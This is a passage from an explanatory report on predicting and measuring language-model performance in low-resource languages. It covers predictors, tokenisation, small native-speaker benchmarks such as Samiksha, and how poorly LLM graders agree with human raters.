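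Ahuja and colleagues tested this by fitting their predictors on languages in the two best-resourced classes and predicting the rest. For XLM-R, both standard methods that learn from a single test did worse than a plain average. The methods that learn from several tests did better, but they could use the low-resource languages' scores on the other ten tests. A language with no benchmark has no such scores, so predictions for it would probably be closer in accuracy to those of the single-test methods.

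The inputs are also less reliable for small languages. URIEL lacks grammatical and sound features for most languages, although it has a location for all of them. Ahuja and colleagues found that geographic distance was the most useful measure of relatedness on every test, and suggest that this complete coverage may be part of the reason. Enevoldsen and colleagues note that web text labelled as a low-resource language is more often unusable or in a different language, so the page count can overstate how much usable text a model had in that language.

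Some predictors avoid these problems by measuring the model on the language itself. The word-translation test needs only a bilingual word list, and Chang and Bafna found that its scores correlate with the quality of sentence translation. The lists average about 4,800 words but vary widely in length. Where some text exists, researchers can also use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) studied software that labels the parts of words for linguists and found that perplexity explained 95% of the variation in error rates between languages. That result covers one model on one narrow task, and low perplexity would not show that a model can answer questions.

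### Whether a prediction survives a new model

A prediction for next year's model assumes that its inputs will matter as much as they do now. That is more plausible if some languages are inherently hard for models than if the gaps come from how developers build the models. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on this question in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and concluded that design choices explain most of the gaps.

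The usual text encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what a reader sees as one letter can consist of several parts, each taking three bytes. If a developer trains a model on the same number of bytes or tokens in every language, the Hindi data contains less content than the English data.

Early studies found that models did worse in languages whose words take many forms, and researchers took this as a sign that these languages were inherently difficult. Most of the effect disappeared when later studies adjusted for tokenisation and the amount of content in the training data. Training one model on very different languages can also make them interfere with one another. Developers can reduce this interference by giving groups of languages their own parts of the model.

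If Shani and colleagues are right, a regression partly describes the current habits of developers. The evidence from recent models is mixed:

- Enevoldsen and colleagues found that distance from English and tokens per word are closely correlated (r = 0.8), so the apparent effect of grammar may partly be an effect of tokenisation.
- They found no clear effect from how well a model's tokeniser handles a language compared with those of other models. This counts somewhat against the tokeniser explanation, though current tokenisers may be too similar for a difference to show.
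- The average gap to English was 41.7 points for Olmo 2, whose training text is about 90% English, and 7.0 for EuroLLM, whose text is about half English. The two families also differ in other ways, so the training mix may not be the only cause.
- In Guo and Sasano's results, the amount of web text predicted Belebele scores far better for Llama-3.1-8B than for Gemma 3 12B.

The order of languages from easy to hard will probably hold for a while, but the size of the gaps can change greatly from one model to the next. Anyone relying on a prediction should run each new model on the tested languages and fit the weights again, which takes little work because those tests already exist. The review is also limited because most of its studies used standard datasets, which may underrepresent languages with very little text. Better tokenisation can't make up for a lack of text.

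### Building a small test

A useful test for one language can be quite modest if it covers what its users will ask:

1. Choose the tasks. Ask the people who will use the model, or organisations that work with them, what they would ask it. A farm advice service doesn't need a test of university physics.
2. Have native speakers write the items in the language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, warns that items written by a language model can be as poor as machine translation. It suggests school materials as a source of good ones.
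3. Have other native speakers answer every item without seeing the official answer. Rewrite or drop the items on which they disagree.
4. Decide what score is enough before running the model, and write it down. The threshold should depend on what users would do without the model and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. For health advice, a limit on dangerous answers matters more than an average.
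5. Give the items to speakers who did not write or check them, to get a human baseline. If they get 85%, a model with 82% is doing well.
6. Run the model with the prompt and settings that the product will use, and read the wrong answers for formatting problems. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that models put their answer in the required form 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% in Marathi.
7. Compare the lower end of the margin of error with the threshold. On 200 items, a model needs about 85% to be reasonably sure of a true score above 80%.
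8. Keep the items off the public web, so that later models can't learn them.

Samiksha, a health evaluation described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), shows what this takes in practice. The team ran it in India between June and August 2025, in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They interviewed representatives of five health organisations, most of which had already deployed chatbots, and grouped the topics raised into themes such as maternal health and managing chronic conditions. Fifteen native speakers, five per language, then wrote 810 questions and adapted another 780 from English. One Kannada writer asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue. The team ran three models on the 810 new questions, and 23 native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They had no answer key because many of the questions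 have no single right answer.

Workers earned 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each rating task. At those rates, the 1,590 questions cost 15,900 rupees, or about $180. If one worker rated each answer and each pair of answers, the ratings would add about 97,000 rupees, bringing worker pay to roughly $1,300. Most of the project's cost was probably the staff time of three partner organisations, which recruited and trained the workers, reviewed their questions and ran the interviews.

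A smaller community can still learn something from a smaller evaluation. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) sets out a plan for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two varieties of Oshiwambo spoken in Namibia and Angola. Five to ten speakers of each will rate 50 translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and for natural wording. The raters will come from about 40 volunteers who already support the project, which could bias the ratings, as noted in the plan.

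A very small test can also improve a prediction. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added results from ten templates in the left-out language, the average error fell from 6.0 points to 4.2. By their figures, a score from ten templates alone would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the prediction and the test are about equally uncertain. Combining them works better than using either one. Translating ten templates is a small job for a native speaker who is comfortable with mathematics, though the result applies only to school mathematics.

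### Letting a model grade the answers

Most small tests are limited mainly by native speakers' time, so many teams ask a language model to grade the answers. This is riskiest in the languages where speakers are hardest to find, because a model that writes a language badly probably also judges it badly.

In Samiksha, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, graded the same answers as the native speakers. Both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the speakers' ratings varied much more. Each model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.13 with the speakers' ratings and about 0.40 with the other model's. Agreement between two automatic graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

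The model graders and people both ranked Llama-3.1-405B last of the three models. But when comparing two answers, people preferred Qwen3-235B overall while GPT-4o favored Sarvam-M, so a team relying on GPT-4o would have chosen a model that people liked less. Sarvam-M also favored Qwen3-235B, even though some of the answers it graded were its own, so it showed no obvious bias towards itself.

The model graders may not account for all of the disagreement. People's ratings are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. The raters were also not doctors and judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a model may sometimes have been right about a medical fact when they were wrong. Neither point explains much of the disagreement about clarity, on which native speakers are the best available authority.

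The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviews 33 papers that used models as graders, and the problem appears well beyond India. In one paper, agreement between models and people fell most in Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in low-resource languages. A third measured graders' consistency across 25 languages and found a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, far below the 0.9 that XCOPA's translators reached. Graders that were larger or had more multilingual training did not reliably do better.

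Researchers often don't check the grader in the languages where checking matters most. Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the grader with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight made no comparison, and three of those used the grader on low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba.

Before using a model as a grader, a team should have two native speakers rate the same 100 or so answers, then compare the model's agreement with each speaker to the speakers' agreement with each other. The team can also add answers with deliberate faults, such as a changed dose or a sentence in a neighbouring language, and see whether the grader marks them down. If it doesn't, the team can have people grade a smaller number of open questions and otherwise use questions that need no judge, such as those with a number or a fixed choice as the answer.
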